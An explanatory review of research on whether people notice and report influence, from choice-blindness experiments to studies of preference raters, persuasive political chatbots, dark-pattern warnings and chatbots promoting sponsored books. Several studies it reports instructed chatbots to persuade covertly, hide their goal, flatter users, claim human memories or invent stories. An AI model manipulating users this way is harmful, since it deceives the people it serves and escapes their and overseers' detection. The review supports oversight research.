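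People also notice more swaps when someone helps them recall how they chose. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the card trick but guided participants through a careful interview about how they had made some of their choices. According to Marchant and colleagues, people caught 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it. The interview may strengthen the memory of a choice as well as reveal it, so we can't infer from the 80% how much people knew without help. But the result suggests that detection rates are usually low partly because people look back so little when nobody prompts them.

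### Noticing without saying so

Moore and Haggard also worried in 2006 that participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that they had tested close to 500 people, and that many were utterly surprised to learn of the swap. They also thought it would be odd for people to notice a swap, hide that they had, and then insist that they would have noticed one. This is reasonable evidence that some people miss swaps. But it relies on what people were willing to tell the experimenter, which Moore and Haggard had questioned.

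Grassi and colleagues looked for signs of covert detection, or noticing a reversal without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people made 30 choices between colour photographs. After eight of these choices, the screen showed the rejected picture for five seconds before the participant explained the choice aloud. An eye-tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

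Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Of the swaps they let pass, they later picked out 83% from the sheet, and they rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Ten people never objected, yet they identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who objected to only some swaps often explained that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had gone wrong. At the first two swaps, one participant exclaimed that this wasn't the picture they had chosen, then calmly explained why they had chosen it.

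Confabulation is sincere, so that participant was not confabulating. Eight of the ten silent participants said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, apparently knowing that it was the wrong one. Some people who gave fluent explanations in the older experiments may also have been playing along. Johansson and colleagues found no signs of lying in their transcripts, but people who think they are following the rules of a game may not talk like liars.

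People who pick out a swapped pair from a sheet may not have noticed the swap when it happened. Once they know that some pictures were wrong, they can look at a pair, work out which picture they would have chosen, and recall seeing the other. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They got better evidence before showing the sheet, when they asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. Without any hint, 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps.

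The second experiment tested 23 people with black-and-white photographs of faces. They reported 60% of the swaps, but could later pick out only 29% of those they had not reported, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people covertly detected about two-thirds of all unreported swaps. Because the two rates differ so much, that average is a poor guide to any new material. The original card trick also used faces, so its rate was probably closer to 29%.

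In both experiments, pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at correct ones, whether or not people reported the swap, as we would expect if the silent participants were surprised. Evidence is limited for the most interesting swaps, which people neither reported nor identified later. The first experiment had usable recordings of just 16 such swaps, from 11 people, and the widening was too small to be statistically significant. In the second experiment, pupils did widen at these swaps. People may have noticed them and forgotten by the end, or pupils may widen at a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils at unreported swaps, and they concluded that people were making a mental effort without being aware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues think awareness is more likely, but pupil size alone can't show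 which explanation is right.

Grassi and colleagues also concede that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use card tricks. Someone who presses a key and sees the wrong picture can blame the computer. Someone who watches an experimenter hand over a photograph has strong evidence that it is the one they picked, and may reasonably conclude that their memory is wrong. Neither "blindness" nor "detection" describes this case well, because the person sensed a mismatch but then dismissed it.

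### Raters of AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the task that produces preference labels. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset released by Anthropic. For each pair, they read a question and clicked on the better answer, and for about half the pairs they then had to explain their choice in writing. For four of these pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and no longer showed the other answer.

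Raters pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected to any. One rater, comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then presented the other answer as the rater's choice. That answer said Lucifer is itself a planet, but the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

That rater was not typical. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which answer they described, and then checked the results.

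| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the swaps therefore led to the classic result, in which people defend the option they had rejected. Wu interprets the 69 explanations that fitted the original answer as a sign that raters had detected the swap implicitly. But those raters may have explained their choice from memory without reading the page again. If so, they never saw the swap, and their explanations don't show whether they would have noticed it. The vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", could also have come from raters who were hurrying to finish.

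Some raters noticed the swaps without objecting, which is the kind of covert detection that Grassi and colleagues describe. Nine raters who had never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that this makes no practical difference to a rating platform, because a rater who notices but doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label as one who never noticed.

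The 91% figure measures how poorly raters keep track of their own choices on a task they have little stake in. It doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. A missed swap would make a label wrong if the swapped answer went into the training data, but an ordinary pipeline records the rater's original click, which in this experiment came before the swap. A rater could read both answers carefully, choose the better one, miss the swap a second later, and still leave a good label.

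Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when coin-flipping would give 50%. This is a more direct hint about the labels' quality, but the 44% disagreement isn't an error rate, since two careful people can prefer different answers.

The result matters more where a developer relies on raters to catch mistakes. For example, a developer might hope that asking raters to explain their choices will reveal a software bug that mixes up the two answers. Wu's raters would have missed most of these mix-ups. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a mix-up easier to spot.

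### Is this a test of noticing persuasion?

A swap experiment tests whether people remember what they chose, compare it with what they are shown, and are willing to object if the two differ. A user whom a chatbot has persuaded to choose a fixed-rate mortgage may do well on all three and still have nothing to object to. They remember choosing that mortgage and the paperwork matches, because the chatbot affected the choice before they made it.

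For that reason, persuasion might be harder to notice than a swap, but it might also be easier, because people know that salespeople and campaigners are trying to persuade them and may be on their guard. They have no reason to expect an experimenter to switch their photographs. A little suspicion can matter a lot, as it did for the students who watched a researcher fumble with an error message. The detection rates in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often users notice influence, or to set an upper limit on it.

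The experiments by Strandberg and colleagues come closest to the overseer's problem because the reversal itself changed what people thought. Participants who accepted a false answer and then moved towards it had been influenced by an answer they had seen on the screen, read aloud and not corrected. A chatbot could have a similar effect without any sleight of hand, by summarising a user's view slightly wrongly and asking them to elaborate.

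An overseer who sees only ratings and complaints can't distinguish users who notice and keep quiet from users who never notice. The reasons Grassi and colleagues' participants gave for their silence would easily apply to chatbot users, who may think that they made a mistake or that the chatbot just works that way. The two cases need different remedies, because people who have noticed something will often say so if asked, as 30 of the 41 did in the photograph experiment, but asking helps much less when people haven't noticed. In the experiment with faces, participants who knew there had been swaps and had every pair in front of them still failed to find most of the swaps they had let pass.

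## Can people report how much their opinion has moved?

To report whether a chatbot changed their opinion, users can start by recalling what they thought before the conversation. In the choice-blindness experiments, people could often recall a rating they had given earlier in the same session. But recall is much worse when an opinion has changed, because people tend to remember always having held the new one.

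### Recalling an opinion after changing it

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena*, asked university students how much say students should have over which courses are offered. A week later, they had the students write essays against their own position, a task that can shift people's opinions towards what they have written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, students whose opinions had shifted gave answers close to their new opinions.

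Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, used a discussion instead. They asked high school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools racially, then put students who agreed with each other into small groups. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters and argued hard for the other side. The students moved towards that person's position, and their memories of their first answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had written. The experimenters had warned the students that they would check their memories against the original questionnaires, so the students had little reason to pretend they had been consistent.

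*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) examines persuasion by a text, which is closer to what a chatbot produces. Early in a semester, students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only those with fairly firm answers, 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first of two experiments, 128 of these students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words on the research, randomly assigned to either support or oppose their belief. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating.

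Students who read the opposing article were more likely to change their belief. Students' memories of their first rating leaned towards what they now believed, and the errors tended to be larger for students whose belief had changed more. How well students had understood the article didn't explain the errors.

Some of the change may not have been persuasion. Wolfe and Williams chose students whose first ratings were high or low, so some of the second ratings would have moved towards the middle anyway. They also picked a topic on which they expected students' opinions to change easily, since few students had children. But the memory errors matter even if some students weren't persuaded, because those students had still changed their answers.

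To explain this mistake, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people mostly work out their old attitudes rather than recall them. They start from what they think now and adjust for how much they are likely to have changed. Most people assume that their opinions are stable, so they adjust very little. This method works well for people whose opinions haven't changed, so their accurate answers aren't good evidence that they remember what they used to think.

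The theory also predicts the opposite error when people expect to have changed. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Conway and Ross studied students who had taken a study skills course. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they believed they had improved. The course did not improve their grades. In a 2012 review, the psychologists Briñol and Petty concluded that people overlook real changes and also report changes that never happened.

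### Eleven points of influence, two points reported

People's reports of how much their opinion has moved can be far from the truth. In an invented example, a user rates her support for a congestion charge at 50 on a 100-point scale, talks to a chatbot about it, and then rates it at 62. Without the conversation, she would have reached 51 because of something she read in the news that day. Asked afterwards where she started, she says 60, which implies a shift of 2 points, although the conversation moved her 11.

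Her opinion rose by 12 points. The chatbot moved it by 11 points (62 − 51), but she reports a change of 2 points (62 − 60). If the survey offers only "more favourable", "less favourable" and "no difference", she may well tick "no difference".

Suppose that another user's opinion was at 62 before the conversation, is still at 62 afterwards, and would have been at 62 without it. He went to the chatbot to learn about the subject and feels that he did, so he wrongly remembers starting at 55. He reports a change of 7 points, although the conversation had no influence on his opinion.

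The average reported change for these two users is 4.5 points, and the average influence is 5.5. An overseer who looked only at the averages might think the survey was working quite well, though both users were badly wrong. Developers use ratings to decide which individual answers to reward, so these errors matter even when they cancel out across users.

### Why "more or less favourable?" goes wrong

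Pollsters have asked people about changes in their opinions since at least the 1950s. In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Several women had said the misconduct happened when they were under age. Overall, 38% of voters said the allegations made them less likely to support him and 29% said more likely, but among evangelical Christians more people said "more likely" than "less likely", and some commentators were appalled by the results.

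In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) offer the less alarming explanation that these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists call this response substitution: people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked. A diner who hated the food but liked the service may rate the service as terrible if the form has no question about the food. In the same way, people asked how far their attitude has moved often report its level, meaning how favourable they are now.

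If people use the change question to express their level of support, they should do so less when they have already had a chance to state it. Graham and Coppock therefore asked a randomly chosen group to state their level of support before answering the change question. This group was about 10 percentage points less likely than the others to report any change. The difference was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, according to the article's *Errata*, which slightly corrects the published figures. We would expect this pattern if people with strong party loyalties are the keenest to express them.

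One of the tests used a list of provisions in the tax cuts that President Trump signed in 2017. Two groups of Republicans saw the same list, but only one group could say how much they supported the cuts before being asked whether the list had changed their support. In the group that went straight to the change question, 70% said the list made them more supportive and none said less. In the group that stated their support first, 30% said more and 11% said less. The groups were small, with 37 and 47 people, but a difference between 70% and 30% is hard to attribute to chance.

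The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose it makes everybody slightly more favourable to the congestion charge, and the developer then asks whether the conversation made people more or less favourable. Supporters will tend to answer "more" and opponents "less". The developer might conclude that the chatbot is polarising its users when it is pushing them all the same way.

### Asking for the two opinions separately

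Graham and Coppock point out that a change question requires three steps at once. People have to work out what they think, work out what they would have thought without the information, and compare the two. Their counterfactual question splits this up:

1. The survey reminds people of the information and asks for their opinion now, on an ordinary scale.
2. It then asks them to imagine that they didn't know the information, and to answer the same question again.
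3. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first.

In the notation for influence, Y(1) − Y(0), people report Y(1) directly and guess Y(0), so the method can only be as good as that guess. The user in the invented example, who thinks she started at 60, will probably also guess that she would be at about 60 without the chatbot, and the subtraction will again give 2. The method does remove the temptation to use the question to show support for one's side, because people have already had the chance to do that in the first step.

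Graham and Coppock built a randomised experiment into the survey to measure the true average effect and check each question's accuracy against it. They mostly chose facts that few people would already know. Some participants read a description that included the fact, others read the same description without it, and both groups gave their opinion. The difference between the groups' average opinions was the benchmark. Each group then gave counterfactual answers by imagining being in the other's position. A third group read the full description and answered the change question.

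One description was of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The table shows how the accusation affected support for him, as measured by each method. The lower two rows are in points on a seven-point scale, and a minus sign means he lost support.

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question | 87% less likely to support him, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 19% more likely |
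| Counterfactual question | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the change question suggested that the accusation reduced Democrats' support for Cornish and left Republicans' support about the same. In the experiment, however, Republicans' support fell by two points, while Democrats' support was about the same with or without the accusation, probably because few of them would have backed him anyway. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly showed a larger drop among Republicans, but Democrats overstated their change and Republicans reported only about half of theirs.

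Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, with ten pieces of information and two parties. The change question gave an effect in the opposite direction to the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. In two of those three cases, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one could be distinguished from zero (the article gives this as all three, which the *Errata* corrects). In the third, the Cornish example, Democrats believed that the accusation had lowered their support by half a point, a clearly measurable amount, but the experiment found no effect.

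Guessing would get the direction wrong in about 10 of 20 comparisons, so the change question's 12 errors don't prove that it is worse than chance. Many of the true effects were also close to zero, so the direction of the experimental estimate was itself partly luck. But a question that does no better than chance is no use as a warning of influence. The counterfactual question did much better, getting the direction wrong in only 3 of 20 comparisons, though its estimate of the size of the effect still differed significantly from the experiment's in 6 of the 20.

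These are all averages over groups, so they can't show whether the individuals who reported a change were those who had changed.

### An indictment and a conviction

Most news reaches people before pollsters do, so pollsters can't withhold it from half of them to measure its effect. In June 2023, federal prosecutors indicted Donald Trump on charges of mishandling classified documents, and polls soon found that more than nine in ten Americans had heard about it. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,011 people later that month and randomly assigned each person either change questions or counterfactual ones.

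Among people planning to vote in the Republican primary, 43% of those who got the change question said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump, and 16% said less likely. Those who got the counterfactual question put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average and guessed that it would have been 65.7% if they hadn't known about the indictment, which implies that the indictment lowered it by 1.6 points. The two questions also gave opposite results on whether the indictment had convinced these voters that Trump mishandled secrets. Far more of those who got the change question said they had become less convinced than said they had become more convinced, while answers to the counterfactual question implied that voters had become slightly more convinced, by 2.5 points.

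The counterfactual questions used a 0–100 scale, so people could report even a one-point change, but 69% of the Republican primary voters gave the same number both times they were asked about their vote. The indictment may have made no difference to them. Barari and colleagues acknowledge that these voters may instead have repeated their first answer out of laziness, or let it influence their second. Either habit would hide real influence from the indictment.

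People without a party to support gave more similar answers to the two kinds of question. Among those who planned to vote in neither primary, answers to the counterfactual question implied practically no effect on their vote, an average of 0.3 points according to the study's *Errata*. Their answers to the change question leaned against Trump, but nearly half reported no change. This fits response substitution, but it doesn't establish that the counterfactual answers were right, because there was no experiment to compare them with.

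Trump's conviction in New York the following year allowed a harder test. The polling company YouGov was interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, and the jury found Trump guilty on 30 May 2024, while one of these waves was under way. About 38% of the panel had answered before the verdict and 62% after it. Researchers could compare the two groups' actual voting intentions and check what each person had said in earlier waves.

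Among people who had supported Trump in the previous wave, about 60% said after the verdict that it had made them much more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, all respondents had said how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and how they would vote if it didn't. About 10% of his supporters said they would stick with him only if he wasn't convicted. Answers to the change question implied that the conviction had helped Trump, while answers to the counterfactual question implied that he would lose about a tenth of his supporters. In the panel, support was only 1.5 percentage points higher among those who answered after the verdict, a difference small enough to be chance.

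Among the 10%, only about 66% still supported Trump in the new wave before the verdict, compared with about 94% of his other supporters. The gap was no wider after the verdict, although support among the 10% should have collapsed if they had predicted their own behaviour correctly. They had also been less steady supporters months earlier. When they said a guilty verdict would put them off, they seem to have been expressing lukewarm support, so the counterfactual question too can measure the level of an attitude instead of a change in it.

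The panel measures how much support changed after the verdict, whereas the counterfactual question measures the difference in support between a conviction and an acquittal. For example, a voter who thinks the two verdicts equally likely might have an 80% chance of voting for Trump after an acquittal and a 60% chance after a conviction. Before the verdict, this voter's chance should be 70%, so a conviction lowers it by 10 points, although the difference between the two verdicts is 20. People who expected a conviction might therefore have adjusted already. But when the researchers looked separately at supporters who hadn't expected one, the verdict had no visible effect on them either.

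The test was harder than any an overseer would need to give. It asked people to predict how they would react to news they hadn't yet heard, whereas a user at the end of a chat knows their current opinion and only has to recall their earlier one. Opinions about Trump in 2024 were also unusually settled. A chatbot could have more influence on a subject that users have barely thought about, and it isn't clear whether people would be better or worse at reporting that influence.

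### Judging which message is more persuasive

A researcher can ask people how persuasive they found a message instead of how far their opinion has moved. Before paying to broadcast an anti-smoking advertisement, for example, health campaigns routinely show several versions to a test audience and keep the ones people rate most convincing.

In *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness* (2018), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe gathered studies that measured both how persuasive people thought two messages were and how persuasive each actually was. The higher-rated message was the more persuasive one in only 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. O'Keefe concluded that campaigns shouldn't rely on such ratings to choose between messages.

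Health communication researchers Noar, Barker and Yzer objected in *Measurement and design heterogeneity in perceived message effectiveness studies* (2018) that the studies differed too much in design and in what they asked people to rate for a single figure to settle the matter. People could be rating the message ("This advertisement was convincing") or their own reaction to it ("This advertisement makes me want to quit"), and one kind of rating could predict persuasion better than the other. Defenders of the ratings could also cite an older review by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages* (2007), which found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes or intentions afterwards.

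Both results can be true because they measure different things. If a thousand smokers watch the same advertisement, those who already want to quit will tend to call it convincing and to say afterwards that they intend to quit. This produces a sizeable correlation between ratings and intentions even if the advertisement persuaded nobody. The correlation doesn't show whether a second advertisement would have worked better, which is what the people running a campaign need to know. The objection about mixed methods is fair, and better-designed ratings may do better than 58%, but the correlation of 0.41 isn't enough to show that they do.

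Like the campaign, someone checking an AI system for unwanted influence needs to find the more persuasive message, but to examine it more closely rather than to use it. Asking raters which of two chatbot answers would sway people more is cheap, and it might identify an answer that is much pushier than the other. For two answers of similar quality, O'Keefe's figure suggests that raters would do only slightly better than guessing.

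## Does recognising persuasion protect people from it?

A shopper can recognise a sales pitch without knowing how much it has influenced them. Recognising a persuasion attempt is easier than measuring its effect, and it might be enough to protect people if they resist the attempts they recognise.

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, set out the standard account of how recognising persuasion could protect people. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, it draws on beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect the mind, and whether they are effective and fair. People form these beliefs through experience, and they respond differently once they recognise a tactic. For example, a customer may be pleased to hear that a jacket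 suits him, but if he remembers that the assistant earns a commission, he may discount the compliment and think less of the assistant.

Friestad and Wright's model describes how people cope with persuasion, which doesn't always mean resisting it. A customer may recognise that a salesperson's compliment is meant to make a sale, and still buy the jacket because he likes it. People can also fail to use what they know about persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a persuader's motives depends on how easily such motives come to mind and how much attention they have to spare. Someone absorbed in planning a holiday with a chatbot may have little attention left for this.

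### "It works on other people"

Persuasion knowledge is also of limited use to people who think persuasion mostly works on others. In 1983, W. Phillips Davison called this belief the third-person effect. Monck, in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes one of Davison's examples, from two American surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five people said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected it to change other people's attitudes.

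In 2002 Pronin, Lin and Ross named a similar pattern the "bias blind spot": people see how biases affect other people's judgment but not their own. In one sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% considered themselves less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more biased. Pronin and Kugler later traced the blind spot to introspection. People judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but look for their own biases by examining their thoughts and feelings. Because biases work unconsciously, people find none this way and take that as evidence that they are unbiased. Pronin and Kugler also recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected their answers. The speakers persuaded themselves that it probably hadn't, but the recordings didn't persuade listeners.

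These comparisons don't show whether people underrate the effect on themselves or, as Davison wondered, overrate the effect on everyone else. To find out, researchers have to measure the influence as well as ask people about it. In 2008, Nolan and colleagues did this for household energy use and found that neighbours' behaviour affected it more than people believed.

Wilson, Houston and colleagues studied anchoring, the pull that a number can have on an unrelated estimate, in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). Students copied down an ID number, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated that number. Afterwards, many said that the ID number had not affected their estimate. Those who said this guessed 365 on average, compared with 219 among students who had never seen an ID number.

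In another of their experiments, students copied numbers for what they thought was a study of handwriting, then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. When asked later, 86% said the numbers had not affected their estimate. Among these students, those who had copied five pages of numbers guessed 3,110 on average, and those who had copied one page guessed 1,402. The numbers had therefore affected at least some of the students who said they had not.

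An arbitrary number is a much simpler influence than a chatbot's argument, and people have less reason to suspect it. But overconfidence seems to matter with ordinary persuasion too. In 2002, Sagarin and colleagues studied what they called the illusion of invulnerability. They concluded that people learn to resist misleading advertisements when they see both that the advertiser is trying to manipulate them and that they could be fooled.

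### What it takes to undo an influence

Wilson and Brekke argued in 1994 that people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them.

A person can fail at any of these. The invented user's support for a congestion charge would have been 51 without the chatbot and is now 62. She may not notice the influence, because the conversation felt like research. She may notice it but see no reason to correct it, because she thinks the arguments were good. She may get the direction wrong, deciding that such a pushy chatbot must have put her off, and raise her support to 65. She may get the size wrong, taking off 2 points or 20 when the influence was 11. Or she may know the direction and size of the influence and still be unable to adjust. If the chatbot frightened her with a story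 about a sick child, she may stay frightened after learning that it made the story up.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether motivation helps by offering dinner for two to the student with the most accurate answer. The ID number swayed students just as much when the prize depended on the question about physicians. The prize did lead them to think the number had influenced them less than it influenced others.

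The experiment with the 365 and 219 physicians tested warnings about anchoring. The researchers warned seven groups among its 408 students, in different words and at different times, and asked them not to let anchoring affect them. All seven groups still gave higher estimates than the students who saw no ID number.

The warned students do seem to have tried to correct their estimates. Some were warned, correctly, that a large number would raise their estimates. When they received this warning before comparing the ID number with the number of physicians, their average guesses were between 487 and 539. Students who were wrongly told that a large number would lower their estimates guessed 641 on average. Another group first gave estimates averaging 745, then received the warning and lowered them, but not by enough. Students could learn from a warning which way to adjust, but not how far. The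 warnings also did more to convince students that other people were susceptible to anchoring than that they themselves were.

People who know about an influence can also overcorrect for it. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of priming experiments, which test how bringing an idea to mind affects a later judgment. People with kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise it is there for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without priming. Across the studies in the review, awareness sometimes removed a bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. Developers will therefore have to test each particular warning to know whether it protects users.

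### One chatbot, three disclosures

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether knowing this reduces a chatbot's influence, and whether knowing the chatbot's goal reduces it more.

The researchers recruited 1,500 UK adults and asked each for their attitude to one of 60 policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment. Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot and gave their attitude again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

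The chatbot was identical for everyone, and only the disclosure varied. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their banner said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

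The averages in the last three rows of this table are for a person who started out neutral about the policy.

| Measure | No disclosure | "AI-generated" label | Label plus aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreement that the chatbot "tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
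| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |

The label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect on attitudes of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it contained little news, because 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. (About 30% of them even remembered seeing a label.)

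Showing people a card with the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the card helped people notice the influence and showed them its direction, but not its size. It also seems to have made them argue back. Of the people who saw the card, 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, about twice the share in either of the other groups.

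Only 79% of the group correctly recalled the disclosure at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that if the disclosure affected only those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. The chatbot would still have influenced them somewhat, but that isn't necessarily a failure to resist, since people can reasonably accept a good argument from someone they know to be a campaigner.

Part of the reduction may also come from how people reported their attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes by asking for them, and people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Its effect could also fade as people get used to such cards. But the effect could be larger outside the experiment, where users could read the card and leave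 instead of having to chat for at least two rounds.

Even without a disclosure, people were fairly aware of the persuasion. They averaged 4.6, above the middle of a scale built from statements such as "I was aware that my conversation partner was trying to persuade me", but they still moved 12.6 points. Awareness also brought little resentment. People who had read that the chatbot would hide its goal tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them, and they were not clearly angrier than the others. They did find the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

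In this experiment, people rated the chatbot as more manipulative and less likeable in the group where it had the least influence. An overseer who saw only these ratings would wrongly conclude that it had influenced that group more than the others. The differences in ratings reflected what people knew about the chatbot's aim. A developer who disclosed a chatbot's purpose could therefore get worse ratings than one who hid it.

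### Warnings during the conversation

Users might resist persuasion better if they were warned while it was happening. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation on social media. The researchers scripted ten "dark patterns", ways of steering users that may go against their interests, into the two conversations. The chatbot flattered participants, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics they hadn't raised, or gave harmful advice. After each attempt, participants chose whether to follow its suggestion.

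One group of 30 had no help. Two groups of the same size read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example. The other two groups saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. Whenever a separate AI model detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, and a message named the suspected pattern and prompted the user to reflect. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

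Participants without help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steers, compared with 53.7% for those who could dismiss the dog's warnings. For example, half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. The other three groups followed between 59% and 63% of the steers, and none differed significantly from the group without help. Having to write a reply had no detectable extra benefit.

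The warnings that worked did not measurably raise awareness. At the end, participants rated how present dark patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). The average was 3.1 with dismissible warnings and 3.5 without help. Participants could also flag suspicious messages during the chat, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted dark patterns. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in awareness.

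Still, a rating of 3.1 is strange from people who had just seen a dog bark about 13 times. They may not have believed the dog, since about four of its barks were at messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. They may also have avoided whatever it barked at without deciding for themselves whether it was manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise this danger, and describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. The dog helped people avoid the worse hotel, but someone who wanted to mislead them could use a similar one to steer them towards it.

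Some participants in the experiment may also have recognised persuasion without resisting it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories more often than any other pattern, 14% of the time, yet they followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. The people who flagged the claims may not have been the ones who followed the suggestions, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it promoted. They also cite a shopping study in which a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering.

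People may know that a system is steering them and still go along with it, or they may resist without reporting that they noticed anything. If developers judged warnings by how many users reported manipulation, they could discard a warning that changes users' behaviour and keep one that only affects what users report.

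## Do users notice when an AI system influences them?

Most people who use a chatbot aren't told its aims, so whether they notice its influence depends on what they can pick up from the conversation. Shopping is a convenient test because researchers can count how often people choose a promoted product and then ask them whether the shop seemed to favour any products.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone choosing without any steering would pick one about 20% of the time.

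Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results. In the other four, a chatbot recommended books. The neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the same plain way. The persuading chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The labelled version had the same instructions, but people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The covert version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

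| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, covert | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself to how many people chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who did. They tested five leading models from different companies and found no significant differences between them.

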